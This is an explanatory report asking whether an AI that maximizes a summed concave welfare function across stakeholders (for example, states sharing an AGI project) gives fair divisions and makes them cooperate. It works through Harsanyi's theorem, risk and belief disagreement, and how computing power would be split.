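# Does maximizing the sum of stakeholders' welfare make an AI fair and its stakeholders cooperative?

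## What is summed concave welfare, and why would maximizing it lead to cooperation?

Summed concave welfare is a rule for making one decision on behalf of several parties. For each option, the rule takes a number for how well each party would fare, applies a concave function (one that rises more and more slowly) to each number, and adds up the results. It then selects the option with the highest total. Welfare economists use rules of this kind to judge public policy, and network engineers use them to share out bandwidth. AI researchers have adopted them as objectives for systems that serve people with different interests, sometimes hoping that an even-handed rule will also make those people cooperate.

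A proposed treaty shows why such a rule is needed. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a project in which the United States, Britain, Japan, Germany and a few other countries would build one AI able to do essentially all economically useful work. Votes would be proportional to equity, and the United States would hold 52% of them, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Choosing the "alignment targets", the basic statement of what the AI should aim at, would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The treaty would settle who has a say over the targets, but it leaves open what the AI should do under those targets when Japan and Canada want different things from it. Firms that share a model have the same problem on a smaller scale.

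A *stakeholder* is any person, firm or state whose interests the AI should serve. A stakeholder's *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that stakeholder. A *welfare function* combines all the utilities into one score, which the AI maximizes. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) proposes this as a general way to build fairness into AI. The designer lists the feasible ways to distribute some resource, writes down a utility function for each stakeholder, picks a welfare function, and uses an optimizer to find the best distribution. In the paper's running example, a bank automates its mortgage decisions. The stakeholders are the loan applicants, and perhaps also the bank, its stockholders and the surrounding community.

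### The formula

Summed concave welfare has the form

W = Σ wᵢ f(uᵢ)

where uᵢ is the utility of stakeholder i, wᵢ is the weight that stakeholder carries, and f is

f(u) = u^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≠ 1, and f(u) = log u for α = 1.

The parameter α, called *inequality aversion*, sets how sharply f bends. At α = 0, f is a straight line and W is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1, W is the sum of the logarithms of the utilities. With equal weights, this sum ranks outcomes exactly as the product of the utilities does. That product is called *Nash welfare*, after the mathematician John Nash. As α goes to infinity, only the worst-off stakeholder counts, a rule called *maximin* and associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

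An invented case shows the dial at work. States A and B share an AI and must choose one of three plans for it.

| Plan | A's utility | B's utility | Sum (α = 0) | Sum of square roots (α = 0.5) | Product (α = 1) | Lowest (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4.16 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4.38 | 21 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 | 16 | 4 |

The plain sum picks X. The rule switches to Y once α passes about 0.27, and to Z at about 2.6. All three plans are *Pareto efficient*, because moving from any one of them to another makes somebody worse off. A fourth plan with utilities 6 and 3 would not be efficient, since Y gives A more and B the same amount. α therefore determines who gets what, and so do the weights. If A has four times B's weight, the logarithmic rule picks X instead of Y.

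Chen and Hooker tested the effect of α in a small experiment on a standard dataset of German credit records. They predicted each applicant's chance of repaying and divided a fixed fund among the applicants under several values of α. With the plain sum, older applicants, whose predicted repayment was better, received a larger share of what they had asked for than younger ones. The sum of logarithms narrowed this gap but lowered the overall share of requests that the bank could approve. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies the same family of welfare functions, under the name "α-fairness", to teams of learning agents, and *When to Ask a Question* (2026) applies it to deciding when a generative AI tool should stop and ask its user for clarification.

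### What the utilities have to measure

The table treats a 4 for A and a 4 for B as the same amount of good, which is a strong assumption. *Ordinal* information about a stakeholder is only a ranking, such as A preferring X to Y and Y to Z. *Cardinal* information adds the relative sizes of the gaps, so we can meaningfully say that A loses as much going from X to Y as from Y to Z. Neither kind relates A's utility to B's. That requires an *interpersonal comparison*, which is a judgment about how one stakeholder's utility level or gain compares with another's.

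Different values of α require different comparisons between people's utilities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. The plain sum requires comparable gains but not comparable levels, while maximin requires comparable levels. A sum of square roots requires both and a meaningful zero, because adding the same constant to everyone's utility can change how it ranks outcomes.

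AI training relies mostly on people's choices. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, the developer fits a reward function to the comparisons, and the model is then trained to get high reward while staying close to where it started. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives this definition and adds that the usual statistical model of the comparisons cannot represent people who differ in their preferences. For the same reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RLHF as an economics problem, in which somebody has to elicit people's preferences and combine them, and the central question is whose preferences the model ends up with.

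### The case for logarithms

The logarithmic rule has a clear advantage over the rest of the family when nobody can say how A's units relate to B's, because rescaling either stakeholder's utilities doesn't change which option it picks. For example, multiplying all of B's utilities in the table by ten changes nothing about what B wants. But the plain sums for X, Y and Z become 20, 37 and 44, so the utilitarian rule switches from X to Z. The lowest utilities become 10, 7 and 4, so maximin switches from Z to X. The products become 100, 210 and 160, so the logarithmic rule still chooses Y.

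*Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) uses this fact to argue for the sum of logarithms. It considers someone choosing for a group without knowing which member they are. A utilitarian would maximize the average utility over the people they might turn out to be, while an egalitarian would maximize the utility of whoever does worst. Both need a scale for each person's utility. The utilitarian also needs a probability of being each person, and the egalitarian needs a zero point for each person. If the scale is wrong, either one can end up giving everything to one person. In Garrabrant's example, the utilitarian gives everything to Cookie Monster, who gets an enormous amount of utility from each cookie, and the egalitarian gives everything to Oscar the Grouch, whose utility can never rise above a tiny amount.

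Garrabrant thinks the probabilities and the zero points are things one can make some headway on, and has no direct answer for the scales. But suppose the first two are in hand, the AI may randomize between options, and some option gives everyone positive utility. Then there is a set of scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian recommend the same thing, and the way to find it is to maximize the average logarithm of utility. The proof is short:

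1. Find the option that maximizes the average logarithm. Changing anyone's scale only adds a constant to that average, so the option does not depend on the scales.
2. Now choose scales on which everyone's utility at that option is exactly 1.
3. At 1, the logarithm has the same slope as utility itself. If shifting a little probability towards some other option raised average utility, it would raise the average logarithm too, and the option was supposed to be the best already. So the utilitarian is content.
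4. Any option that gave everyone more than 1 would have an average above 1, which the previous step excludes. So the egalitarian is content as well.

In the table, this means dividing A's utilities by 7 and B's by 3. Plan Y becomes (1, 1), with a total of 2. Plan X becomes roughly (1.43, 0.33) and Plan Z roughly (0.57, 1.33). Both have lower totals and lower minimums than Y.

This result is elegant, but its scales are chosen to make the two views agree. A utilitarian who believed that B's suffering really was ten times as intense as A's would have no reason to accept them. Garrabrant partly concedes this, proposing the logarithm as a default when there is no principled way to compare people's utilities, but adds that one might want it for fairness even when there is. After the researcher Caspar Oesterheld questioned in the comments whether the answer was unique, Garrabrant agreed that with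 three or more people, many outcomes can satisfy both views if egalitarianism means only maximizing the lowest utility. The answer is unique if everyone must also end up with equal utility.

The logarithmic rule's choice also depends on where zero is set. If we add 10 to each of B's original utilities, the products become 110, 91 and 56, so the rule now picks X. The same shift doesn't change which option has the largest plain sum. In a comment on Garrabrant's follow-up essay, *The Geometric Expectation*, a reader asks how far to shift a utility that can go negative, given that the answer depends on the shift. For states that share an AI, the natural candidate for zero is the welfare each would have without the agreement, but they may well disagree about what that is.

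### Two places for the curve

So far, the concave function has been f, which the designer applies to utilities. A person's utility can also be concave in money, computing power or some other resource. The two kinds of concavity are easy to confuse because both favor more equal distributions.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their income. Someone on $10,000 has utility 100 and someone on $160,000 has utility 400, and an extra dollar adds four times as much utility for the poorer person. A designer who simply adds up utilities, with no aversion to inequality, would therefore give the dollar to the poorer person. If the designer also applies f with α = 0.5, each unit of utility the poorer person gains counts twice as much as one the richer person gains, because the poorer person's utility is lower. The dollar then counts eight times as much if it goes to the poorer person.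 *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) gives the general rule that the weight on an extra dollar for someone is the slope of their utility with respect to income multiplied by the slope of f at their level of utility.

The bend in utility is a factual claim about the person, but it is hard to check. Economists often infer it from people's reluctance to gamble, and Hammitt argues that this inference fails because many different measures of wellbeing fit the same choices. The bend in f is a value judgment by the designer. "A dollar means more to the poor" is a reason to bend utility, not f, so an argument that goes from diminishing returns to α = 1 has usually confused the two.

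People seem to easily confuse the declining marginal utility of goods with a declining value of utility itself. Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, had subjects rate how good various amounts of money or years of life would be for an individual, and then judge distributions described in terms of those ratings. The ratings already rose more slowly at high amounts, but subjects discounted high ratings again when judging the distributions, as though utility itself had declining marginal utility.

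That could be double counting or a real preference for helping the worse-off, and a recent survey somewhat supports the second reading. In *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026), Layard and Oparina asked 2,068 British adults how valuable it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels. If a step from 2 to 3 is worth 100, the median respondent valued a step from 9 to 10 at 49. That corresponds to an α of 0.48, close to the sum of square roots. The estimate was 0.61 among respondents who said the question made complete sense to them and slightly below zero among those who said it made no sense. If the aversion to inequality were only confusion, we would expect the opposite pattern. Still, respondents were judging strangers' lives and had nothing of their own at stake. Layard and Oparina also note that when economists find a concave welfare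 function over *incomes*, they usually attribute it to the diminishing utility of money, which leaves α at zero.

### From a formula to cooperation

The full case for having an AI maximize summed concave welfare runs like this:

1. The maximum is Pareto efficient, so no possible mutual gain goes to waste.
2. Because of diminishing returns, a gain counts for more when it goes to a stakeholder who has little.
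3. The division that results is therefore fair.
4. Stakeholders therefore have reason to report their interests honestly, and to take part.

The argument depends most on its last "therefore". Efficiency is a mathematical property and fairness is a moral judgment, but the claim that parties will be honest and participate is a prediction about how self-interested parties behave. A party can agree that a division is fair and still prefer a bigger share.

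Most of the people whose work supports a step of this argument do not hold the whole argument. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that derives a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice under risk. Garrabrant argues for the logarithm as a fair compromise. Eric Drexler argues in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that parties with logarithmic utility from resources have less to fight over when AI is about to multiply those resources. In his argument, the logarithm describes the parties' own utility, not the AI's objective.

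Training objectives with a logarithm in them tend to have narrower aims. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), Zhong and colleagues in 2024 learned a separate reward for each party and then trained one shared model under the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules in turn. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, want a personalized model to be equally accurate for every social group it adapts to. They treat the model's behaviour towards each of m groups as a separate agent with a return Rᵢ, which rewards correct and well-personalized answers and penalizes gaps in correctness between groups, and they maximize the expected value of

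(1/m) Σ [Rᵢ + λ log(Rᵢ + ε)]

where λ sets the strength of the logarithmic term and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. Their reason for the extra term is that the average alone may favour majority or high-performing groups. The objective is a blend of α = 0 and α = 1: an extra unit of return counts for 1 + λ/(Rᵢ + ε), which is large for a group doing badly and never drops below 1. The blend gives up the logarithm's indifference to units. That costs little here, since one reward formula scores every group. Nguyen and colleagues make no claim that the groups will cooperate, and the groups are in any case simulated personas.

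*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to making the full argument. It trains a language model to maximize √(UL), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's own, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does. The paper argues that this score "enforces fairness" because it is zero if either side gets nothing, that its diminishing returns steer training towards the side with less welfare, and that it reflects the "cooperative nature" of the exchange better than a plain sum does. Users in the study rated the trained model's answers 11.3% higher. But L is a formula the researchers wrote, combining answer quality, brevity and marks for well-formed reasoning, so the party it represents cannot misreport what it wants or leave the exchange.

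## Does the maximum use up every mutual gain?

The case for summed concave welfare starts from efficiency, meaning that the AI's choice should leave no way to make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. It is easy to prove that maximizing the sum achieves this when the AI knows what each option leads to. The claim is harder to defend when outcomes depend on chance, and when stakeholders disagree about the facts, it isn't even clear what should count as a mutual gain.

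### The proof and its converse

Suppose every weight is positive and f always rises. Let x be an option with the highest score, and suppose some other option y made one stakeholder better off and nobody worse off. Then f(uᵢ) would be higher at y for that stakeholder and at least as high for everyone else, so y would have a higher weighted sum than x. That contradicts the choice of x, so no such y exists.

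The proof requires every stakeholder's gain to raise the score, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. Maximizing the plain sum is therefore efficient, and so is maximizing a sum of squares, even though that rewards inequality. Maximin doesn't guarantee efficiency, because a gain to one stakeholder may leave the score unchanged. It scores (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, so an AI using it may pick (4, 4), leaving B five units worse off without helping A. An AI that gives a stakeholder zero weight can waste that stakeholder's welfare in the same way. If the designer leaves some people off the list of stakeholders, the AI can harm them without limit and still be efficient for those on the list.

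Conversely, almost any efficient outcome maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Plans X, Y and Z, which states A and B were considering, have utilities (10, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4). If A's weight is fixed at 1, Plan X has the highest weighted sum when B's weight is below 1.5, Plan Y when it is between 1.5 and 3, and Plan Z when it is above 3.

This works in general only if the achievable utilities form a *convex* set, meaning that any point on a straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. Suppose Plan Y gave (6, 2) instead. It would still be efficient, but no weights would select it, because B's weight would have to be more than four times A's for Y to beat X, and smaller than A's for Y to beat Z. Letting the AI randomize solves this problem. A coin toss between X and Z gives expected utilities of (7, 2.5), which is better for both states than (6, 2), so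 the altered Plan Y is no longer efficient.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a version of this for an AI that takes a series of actions on behalf of two or more parties. Their AI can choose at random among whole policies before it starts, which makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex. On a graph of that set, with A's utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the efficient points lie on the upper-right edge. Through any of them we can draw a straight line that has the rest of the set on or below it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point maximizes the weighted sum. The word "nearly" is needed because some extreme points are maxima only when one party's weight is zero. If the edge curves like a quarter circle, for example, the point where A gets everything is the maximum only when B's weight is zero.

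Making f concave doesn't narrow down which efficient division the AI selects if the weights can be chosen freely. Suppose an efficient division gives A utility p and B utility q, both positive, and maximizes the weighted sum of utilities with weights v and w. In the sum of logarithms, let A's weight be v·p and B's be w·q. The slope of the logarithm is 1/p at p and 1/q at q, so near this division a small gain for A still adds about v times its size to the total, and a small gain for B adds about w times its size. Because the logarithm is concave, no other feasible division then scores higher. An AI that maximizes a weighted sum of logarithms can therefore select any efficient division that gives everyone positive utility, and whoever sets the weights and units decides which one.

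So we can infer very little from efficiency about who gets what. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the same work, Critch (2017) points out that maximizing one player's utility while ignoring the other's is efficient, though we would hardly expect two nations to agree to it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

An AI that acts in the world mostly chooses between gambles, so we need to know what efficiency requires when outcomes are uncertain. In the standard theory of individual choice under risk, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions, we can assign a utility to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The most important condition is independence, which requires that someone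 who prefers P to Q also prefer a 50% chance of P to a 50% chance of Q when the other half of the gamble is the same.

In 1955 Harsanyi applied this theory to a whole society. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) states his theorem with three premises. In this report, the AI takes the place of the paper's "social observer", who ranks gambles on society's behalf.

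1. Each stakeholder's preferences between gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The AI's preferences satisfy them too.
3. The AI respects unanimity. If all stakeholders are indifferent between two gambles, so is the AI. If at least one prefers the first gamble and nobody prefers the second, the AI prefers the first.

It follows that the AI ranks gambles by a weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities, with positive weights.

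By the third premise, the AI must give the same score to any two gambles that give every stakeholder the same expected utility, so its score depends only on the list of expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each stakeholder's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two gambles, and by the second premise the AI's score is halfway too. Averaging two lists of expected utilities therefore averages their scores, and the same holds for any other mixture. The score must then be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities, plus perhaps a constant, because no other function has this property.

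If f is strictly concave, the sum is not linear. For instance, the sum of square roots is higher at the midpoint of two different lists than the average of its values at those lists. An AI that maximizes summed concave welfare must therefore violate either the second premise or the third. Which one depends on whether it applies f to final outcomes or to expected utilities.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring expectations

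Suppose A and B share an AI that can either toss a fair coin or follow a safe policy. The toss gives utilities of (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. The safe policy gives (4, 4) for certain. Let f be the square root.

| | Coin toss | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of each party | 5 | 4 |
| Score if the AI applies f to final outcomes and then averages | 3.16 | 4 |
| Score if the AI applies f to expected utilities | 4.47 | 4 |

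Both parties prefer the toss, but an AI that scores outcomes picks the safe policy because whichever way the coin lands, somebody ends up with nothing. It satisfies the second premise and violates the third. The gain it gives up can be large. With square roots, this AI picks the safe policy whenever that policy gives each party more than 2.5, although both prefer the toss if the safe policy gives them less than 5. With logarithms, it rejects the toss whenever the safe policy gives each party more than zero.

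This can happen even when everyone ends up with something. Mongin and Pivato use an example in which one policy leads to (9, 81) or (81, 9) with equal probability, and another leads to (25, 64) or (64, 25) with equal probability. Both parties prefer the first policy, which gives each an expected 45, compared with 44.5 under the second. But the sum of the square roots is 12 under the first policy and 13 under the second.

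The outcome-scoring AI rejects the toss even when both parties would fare equally, so protecting the loser doesn't fully explain its choice. Suppose the parties shared the same fate, so that the toss gave (10, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Both would still prefer the toss, but the AI would again rate it at 3.16 and the safe policy at 4. The scoring that makes the AI averse to inequality also makes it averse to risk, so it rejects a gamble that both parties want.

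Mongin and Pivato describe a rule, proposed by Marc Fleurbaey, that corrects this. For each outcome, the AI finds the level of utility that would be just as good, according to its welfare function, if every party had it. It then averages those levels. With square roots, (10, 0) is as good as 2.5 for each party, so the original toss scores 2.5, the safe policy scores 4, and the AI still refuses the toss. The shared toss scores 5, the average of 10 and 0, so the AI accepts it. Fleurbaey's rule respects unanimity when everybody faces the same risk or nobody faces any, but it can still override a unanimous preference when the gamble would produce winners and losers.

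An AI that instead applies f to expected utilities picks the toss, as both parties want. But if the coin lands heads, giving A the 10 now scores only 3.16, so the AI would switch to the safe policy if it were still available. If it could toss again instead, it would, since a fresh toss scores 4.47, and after the second toss it would choose a third. This AI satisfies the third premise and violates the second.

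The designer could prevent the reversal by having the AI choose a whole policy at the start and carry it out. Mongin and Pivato mention Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than simply give it to either child. Machina thinks her preference is rationally defensible, although it conflicts with expected-utility theory. Presumably she doesn't draw again after seeing who won. But an AI that re-plans at each step from its current score has no reason to treat the first draw as final, and B has good reason to ask for another. The designer would have to build in the commitment as a separate rule.

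The conflict disappears in one case, when the AI's scoring matches the parties' own attitude to risk. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people choose between gambles, and may not measure how well off they are. Suppose that 10, 4 and 0 measure A's and B's wellbeing, and that each of them, being cautious, maximizes the expected square root of it. The toss is then worth 1.58 to each and the safe policy 2, so both prefer the safe policy, which an outcome-scoring AI chooses. The AI is still adding up square roots of wellbeing, but these are now the parties' own utilities, so the sum has exactly Harsanyi's form.

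The economist Amartya Sen used the distinction behind this case against Harsanyi, arguing, much as Hammitt does, that people's choices between gambles don't single out one measure of their welfare. Mongin and Pivato accept the logic but think some critics wrongly conclude that the utilities *cannot* measure welfare, when the argument shows only that they might not. They add that further assumptions could justify treating the utilities as measures of welfare. For a designer, this means that f causes no conflict if it only reflects the stakeholders' own caution, but does if it also adds aversion to inequality.

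### Diamond's objection

A designer who has to give something up could drop the second premise, that the AI should follow expected-utility theory. Diamond (1967) argued for this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* with a small example. One policy tosses a fair coin to decide which of A and B gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0. A second policy always gives A the 1 and B the 0. The total is 1 either way, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks the two policies equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was clearly better because it gives B a fair chance.

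With equal weights, scoring outcomes with a concave f doesn't favor the coin toss over the certain gift to A, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) get the same score under any f. Scoring each person's expected welfare does favor the toss, which gets 1.41 with square roots, while the certain gift gets 1. People who care about equality therefore have to decide whether they want equal chances or equal results.

Mongin and Pivato discuss Harsanyi's two replies. The first was that someone who chooses for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test what those standards are. Harsanyi's second reply was that the policy favoring A looks unfair only because we ignore the "great lottery of life", in which each person had an equal chance of being the lucky one before anyone knew who would be A and who would be B. On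 this view, B has already had a fair chance, and a further coin toss would not make the policy fairer.

This clever reply equates uncertainty about who one is with uncertainty about what will happen. Simon Grant and colleagues reject that equivalence and let an impartial observer have different attitudes to the two. The reply also does little to persuade parties negotiating over a shared AI. Japan knows that it is Japan, and it's unlikely to accept a treaty that favors the United States just because it might have been the United States.

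Others would weaken the third premise and let the AI override a unanimous preference for a gamble. Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, whose view Mongin and Pivato report, prefer to judge the inequality that actually results. They observe that this approach typically leads to more spending on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which pose a small risk to everyone but hit a few people very hard. That seems reasonable for a government, which has to answer to the victims afterwards, but it is harder to defend to two parties who both understood a gamble and asked for it. Mongin and Pivato find shortcomings in every rule they review, including compromises between equal chances and equal results.

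### When stakeholders disagree about the facts

All of this assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but states negotiating over an AI probably won't. They may disagree about how fast the technology will advance or whether a rival will keep its promises, and such disagreements create a new kind of apparent mutual gain.

Critch and Russell illustrate it with a cake. Alice and Bob own a robot that will either give the whole cake to one of them or split it evenly. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, while Bob thinks the reverse. Each knows what the other believes.

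Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this bet to the even split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of utilities cannot carry out the bet. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Splitting the cake scores 20 whatever r is. Giving all of it to Alice scores 30r, which is more than 20 only if r is above 2/3. Giving all of it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), which is more than 20 only if r is below 1/3. None of these scores depends on the color, so the robot always gives Alice the whole cake, always gives it to Bob or always splits it. It could use the color to break a tie at exactly 1/3 or 2/3, but this doesn't help. At 1/3, for example, Alice never gets more than half the cake, so she can't expect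 more than 20.

To carry out the bet, the robot has to change the weights according to what it sees. The main theorem in Critch and Russell gives the exact rule. At each step, an efficient policy weights each party's expected utility by

(original weight) × (probability that the party gave to what the AI has observed so far)

and it calculates each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure of their color, the weights would have shifted to 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the cake would have scored just 18, so the robot would have split it.

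The rule has the same algebra as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it shifts influence over the AI's goals. The shifts compound. If Alice and Bob disagreed this strongly about a series of independent events and Alice kept being right, her weight would be 9 times Bob's after one event, 81 times after two and 729 times after three. A state with a poor model of the world could lose nearly all its influence over a shared AI this way, even though it agreed to every step in advance. Critch stresses that the shift isn't an extra assumption, since parties who refuse it forgo a bet that they both want.

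This also means that Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ. In the cake example, the robot must count Alice's utility nine times as much as Bob's if the cake is red and a ninth as much if it is green. No single utility function over who gets the cake can do both. Mongin and Pivato show more generally that, under mild conditions, if two people have different utilities and different beliefs, an observer cannot satisfy expected-utility theory with one fixed utility function and also respect all their unanimous preferences. Critch says the efficient AI gets around this by behaving as if a hidden coin had settled both whose beliefs are true and whose utility is worth pursuing, so evidence about the world is also evidence about what to value. Critch admits that this reading is a bit unnatural and that many would call it a type error.

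With a concave f, whether the AI should take the bet depends on whether it applies f to expected utilities or to final outcomes. If it applies the square root to each party's expected utility, calculated from that party's own beliefs, the bet scores 10.39 and the split 8.94, so the AI takes the bet. If it applies the square root to final outcomes, the bet scores 5.48 whichever color appears, so the AI splits the cake.

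### Whether such gains are real

Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet. That adds up to 54, but the bet never produces more than 30 in total, while an even split always produces 40. Their expectations exceed what the bet can produce because they rely on two probabilities that can't both be right. If Alice and Bob averaged their beliefs, each would think red and green equally likely and value the bet at only 15.

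Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, *spurious unanimity*. In one of his examples, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a rich, fast-modernizing neighbor. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they see as backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring only a little extra traffic and leave that way of life intact. Mongin argues that this unanimity gives an international funder no reason to build the bridge, since a preference counts only through the reasons behind it and here those reasons conflict.

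Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Each of two gentlemen gets a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from not fighting and −5 from losing, which is fatal. Fighting is worthwhile for a gentleman only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. Each believes he has at least an 85% chance, so both want to fight. The usual unanimity condition then requires society to prefer the duel.

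They propose that unanimity should count only for options where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. This restriction removes the conflict with expected-utility theory. Society's utility function becomes a weighted sum of the individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its beliefs become a weighted average of the individual beliefs. A robot following this approach with equal weights would split the cake, but it would still toss the coin for A and B, who agree that the coin is fair.

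Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a different test, under which a unanimous preference should count only if some shared belief could justify it for everyone. They argue that trade based on different tastes is fine because tastes, unlike beliefs, can't be wrong. The cake bet fails the test because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to an even split. Alice needs the probability to be above 2/3, and Bob needs it to be below 1/3.

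Unanimity can mislead even when it passes these tests. Mongin and Pivato imagine three possible states of the world, with probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. One policy pays both A and B in the first and third states, and another pays both of them the same amount in the second. A then learns privately that the third state is ruled out, and B learns that the first is. Each now gives the first policy a 96% chance of paying, so they have the same preferences and assign the same odds. But their combined evidence leaves only the second state, where the policy they both prefer pays nothing. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition would already know enough to pool their private information.

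An AI that serves several parties could do the same if they let it see their evidence, and much of the apparent gain from betting might then vanish. Critch and Russell set such cases aside by assuming that the parties already know one another's beliefs and still disagree, an assumption they call critical.

The bet may still be defensible if the disagreement survives. People bet on trivia all the time, and we don't usually think a third party should stop them because one of them must be mistaken. Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that the duel should be stopped, either, only that the fact that both gentlemen agree to it gives society no reason to favor it. Mongin and Pivato report a more radical reply from Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who argue that what looks like a final outcome in one description is still a gamble in a more detailed one. An observer who overrides preferences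 between gambles and judges only final outcomes may therefore reverse the verdict every time someone adds detail.

I think the better reply depends on why efficiency mattered. Mongin asks what an impartial observer should endorse, and on that question his objection to the cake bet seems right. But the case for summed concave welfare also requires predicting which agreements self-interested parties will accept, and they will judge an offer by their own beliefs. Alice and Bob each value a robot that always splits the cake at 20 and one that settles their bet at 27, so the bet makes sharing a robot more attractive. Once they see the cake, however, one of them has nothing. Critch and Russell therefore say only that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets have been settled.

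## Do diminishing returns make the division fair?

An efficient AI can still give one party nearly everything, so any fairness in summed concave welfare has to come from the concavity of f. When the parties are alike, an AI that maximizes the sum will share resources among them, because extra resources do more good for a party that has little. When one party gets more out of each unit, maximizing the sum may favor either party, depending on how concave the designer makes f.

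### Splitting a unit of computing power

Suppose an AI has one unit of computing power to split between two parties, A and B. Each party's utility is v times its share, with v = 4 for A and v = 1 for B. A might have better software that gets four times as much done per hour of computing.

At the best split, an extra sliver of computing power must add the same amount to the score whichever party receives it, since otherwise the AI could raise the score by moving some across. For a party with share s, the sliver adds v^(1−α) × s^(−α) per unit. Setting this equal for A and B gives shares proportional to

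v^((1−α)/α)

The formula doesn't apply when α is 0. In that case A gets everything, because every portion adds more to the score if it goes to A.

| α | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| ∞ | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

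The AI gives more computing power to A, who uses it well, if α is below 1, and more to B, who uses it badly, if α is above 1. If α is exactly 1, v drops out and they get equal shares. Depending on α, an AI that maximizes "a sum of concave functions" may therefore give A almost all the computing power or little more than a fifth of it. A would get about 82% if α were 0.48, the value that Layard and Oparina inferred from British survey answers.

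Welfare functions require the designer to decide how to balance equity against total welfare, which Chen and Hooker count as an advantage. They are probably right, but diminishing returns give the designer no basis for choosing between 1/2 and 2. The split also depends on v, so both parties have a motive to misreport v.

### Diminishing returns in the resource itself

The parties in this example have no diminishing returns of their own, since doubling a party's share doubles its utility. If utility is instead v times the square root of the share, and the AI maximizes the plain sum, the shares are proportional to v², so A gets 16/17 of the computing power and B gets 1/17. Diminishing returns keep B from getting nothing, but few people would call the result fair.

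Returns that diminish faster make the division fairer only up to a point. If utility is v times the logarithm of the share, maximizing the plain sum still gives A four fifths.

Maximizing the plain sum guarantees an equal split only when everybody has the same utility function. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls this egalitarianism "by serendipity". The AI equalizes how much each person would gain from a little more of the resource, and when their utility functions are the same, this happens to make them equally well off.

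Things get worse for B if only B's returns diminish. Suppose A's utility is still 4 times its share, while B's is the square root of its share. Maximizing the plain sum then gives B only 1/64 of the computing power. A is now a mild version of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature whose returns from resources never diminish. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* (Ghatanathoah, 2012) uses this creature to test whether equality rests on diminishing returns. The creature is far-fetched, but a company that can always profit from running one more copy of its software might come close.

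### Sen's objection

Sen's best-known example compares a disabled person with someone who gets twice as much utility from any given income. An AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities would give the disabled person less income. If each person's utility is proportional to the square root of their income, the disabled person would get a fifth of the total income and have a quarter of the other person's utility. With equal incomes, they would have half. Sen calls such a person "doubly worse off" because they get less utility from the same income and are also given less income.

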